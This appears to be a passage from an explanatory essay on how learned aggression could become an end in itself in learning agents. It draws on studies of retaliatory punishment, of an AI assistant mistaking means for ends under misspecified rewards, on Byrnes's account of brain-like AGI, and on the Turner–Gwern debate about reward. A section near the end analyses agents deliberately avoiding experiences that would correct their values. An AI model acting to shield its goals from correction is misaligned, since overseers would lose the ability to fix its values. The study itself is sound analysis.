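In all these cases, the planner pursues the outcome because of a value estimate that experience could correct. For aggression to become an end in itself, the reward itself has to change. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, describe one way this can happen. They studied a game in which a thief can steal and a victim can punish theft. The players learn from rewards during their lives, and evolution shapes what they find rewarding.

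Flexibility lets either player treat different opponents differently, but it also lets an opponent train that player into a bad strategy. In the simulations in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, theft stays flexible and punishment becomes rigid. The simulations develop an idea from MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014).

For example, suppose a theft moves 2 units from victim to thief, and punishing it takes 1 unit from the victim and 3 from the thief. A punished thief loses 1 unit overall and finds this out immediately. Punishing also leaves the victim 1 unit worse off immediately, and it benefits the victim only if the thief steals less in future. A victim who learns from immediate results will therefore stop punishing, and the thief will go on stealing.

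Suppose a victim is born with a taste for punishing thieves, so that each punishment gives it a reward of 2. Its net reward is 2 − 1 = 1, so it never learns to stop. A thief who can learn gives up, and the victim keeps its 2 units at every later meeting while rarely having to punish anyone. Evolution can therefore favour the taste. A thief with an equally strong taste for stealing would lose 1 unit every time it met such a victim, so thieves do better to stay flexible.

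The victims in this example value attacking a thief for its own sake, and would do it even if the thief were about to leave forever. But each was born with this taste and did not acquire it by using attacks as a means to something else.

The game also suggests that a taste for retaliation is more likely to develop than a taste for theft. Theft stayed responsive to its payoff, and an animal that charges at a rival to get its berries is more like the thief than the victim. The outcome depends on how quickly each side learns, and the evidence comes mainly from simulations, though Morris and colleagues also ran an experiment with people.

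### Learning someone else's means as an end

An agent's rewards can also change when it learns what to want from another agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider an AI assistant that watches a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes people choose what they enjoy will mistake a means for an end.

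They prove that this mistake can be disastrous even when it is small. Their example has three states, which we can imagine as waiting for berries to ripen, driving off a rival and feasting. Waiting brings no reward, driving off the rival brings a reward of −1 and feasting brings a large reward. The agent can also stay in the middle state, with a reward of −1 for each step.

Suppose the feast is worth 100, each step of fighting has a reward of −1, and the berries take 100 steps to ripen on average. A full round of waiting, fighting and feasting takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly sets the reward for each step of fighting to 5 instead of −1. A full round then appears to earn 105, or about 1.03 a step, while staying in the fight appears to earn 5 a step. The agent therefore fights forever and never eats, losing 1 a step by the correct measure.

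The agent with the mistaken reward collects 5 again every time it stays in the same state. If 5 were instead the state's stored value, a planner would count it once, as an estimate of what lies ahead, and would move on to the feast because the feast has a higher value.

Marklund and colleagues also show that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can produce the mistake. Suppose people judge each step partly by where it leads, but the program assumes they judge only its immediate reward. With enough data, the program learns the value people place on each step and treats that value as a reward. For example, people who lived through a famine might approve of driving rivals away because food followed. A program trained on their choices could come to treat driving rivals away as good in itself.

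This is a proof about a small invented world rather than an experiment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the real reward is rare and a harmful step towards it is easy to repeat, but they leave a general proof to future work. Still, their argument provides a definite mechanism by which one learner's means could become another learner's end, which Allport's theory lacked.

### Values attached to thoughts

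Learned values may also affect planning before it begins, by influencing what comes to mind. An animal that never thinks of sharing cannot work out that sharing is better. In *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) applies model-free learning to thinking, so that a way of thinking that has been rewarded becomes more likely to occur again.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a similar idea central to his account of brain-like artificial general intelligence, a future AI that could handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, using learning methods like those of the human brain. One part, corresponding to the cortex among other areas, learns about the world and produces thoughts, including plans. Another part, corresponding to areas such as the hypothalamus, has inborn reactions and supplies reward. Learned "thought assessors" connect the two by estimating how good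 or bad each thought is. The agent tends to pursue thoughts with good scores and drop the others.

Byrnes doubts that the brain has any deep division between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. When the brain assigns a high value to a thought, the computation looks the same in both cases. An animal that has often eaten after driving a rival away would find the thought of driving one away attractive in much the same way as the thought of eating, even if it wasn't thinking of food at the time.

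If he is right, aggression that was once rewarded would be more than a leftover response, because it would feel like a good idea to the agent. A clever agent would use its intelligence to pursue it. The agent might also find a new justification for the aggression, since it would be inclined from the start to favor a plan that includes an attractive thought.

But even if the agent could not tell by introspection which kind of wanting it had, the two kinds would still change differently with experience, as a cached value and a primary reward do. Byrnes's account is an argument based on neuroscience. Nobody has built the kind of agent he describes, so the account's consequences for aggression are untested.

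### Correcting old values, or protecting them

The best reason to expect old aggression to fade is that learning continues. Planners may even be able to correct a stored value without another fight, by rehearsing what they know, as Sutton and Barto's simulated learner rehearsed its moves.

In 2014, Gershman, Markman and Otto found evidence of such rehearsal in people. Participants first learned that action A was better than action B. Later, they started from a point after that choice and learned that B's destination was better than A's. When they returned to the original choice, their preference shifted towards B, although they had never tried the whole route with the new rewards.

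A distracting task during the second lesson weakened the shift, and a short rest before the test strengthened it. Distraction during the test made no difference, which suggests that people had already revised their stored values rather than planning during the test. An animal that got sick of berries in its den might likewise lower the value it has stored for "rival gone" while resting, and arrive at the patch with no wish to charge.

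An agent can keep an outdated value by avoiding the experiences that would correct it. This may happen by accident, as with the greedy learner that never tried sharing.

A planner might also avoid correction on purpose. Byrnes gives the example of a parent who suspects that reading nihilist philosophy would stop him caring about his children. He cares about them now, so he has some motivation not to read it. An agent that wants to dominate its rivals and foresees that a long truce would weaken that desire could refuse the truce for the same reason.

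This argument is weak for an agent that attacks only to get food. Such an agent has no reason to protect a mistaken estimate, since a better one would get it more food or spare it useless fights. It should welcome an easy test of whether sharing works. Only an agent that already values dominance as an end, or pursues it without asking what it is for, has a motive to avoid the test. Deliberate avoidance could therefore preserve aggression that had already become an end or a fixed goal, but it doesn't explain how aggression became one. The claim also rests on argument alone, whereas Gershman and colleagues observed stored values being corrected in an experiment, though not one about aggression.

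### Is the reward what the agent wants?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to receive the reward signal. Reward changes the network by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action, and the agent need not represent the reward, let alone want it. We have so far assumed that an agent trained with rewards for food wants food, or at least reward, and Turner disputes the second assumption.

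In Gathering, a reward for apples could therefore produce several different agents. One might seek apples, another might try to remove rivals, and a third might just fire when a rival lines up with its beam. All three would have earned plenty of reward while apples were scarce. The agent that gathered more keys than it could use is experimental evidence that training can leave this kind of ambiguity.

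Turner's argument therefore removes one reason to expect an agent to stop attacking when attacks no longer earn reward, namely that it wanted reward all along. It doesn't follow that the agent wants to attack for its own sake, because the third agent in the example may not want anything.

The main objection to Turner's argument comes from the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses their dispute. A planner that predicts the reward from each course of action and picks the one with the most is seeking reward in a fairly literal sense. Gwern regards model-free learning as only the simplest method available, and cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead, as an example of what Turner's argument leaves out.

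In September 2023, Turner added a note that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods. That limit makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Reward can shape a policy-gradient learner without becoming its goal, and it can be the goal of a planner that calculates future reward. Both positions are mainly about how algorithms work, and neither is enough to tell us what a very capable agent trained with a mixture of methods would want.

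The one-step planner at the food patch doesn't quite fit either description. It searches for the best result, as Gwern's planners do, but it judges results mostly by values learned from earlier rewards. To test whether its goal is food or the rival's removal, an experimenter could adapt Turner's pizza test and offer it a choice between useful food with the rival still there and an empty patch with the rival gone. The experimenter would have to repeat the choice many times, because an old estimate could determine the first few results.
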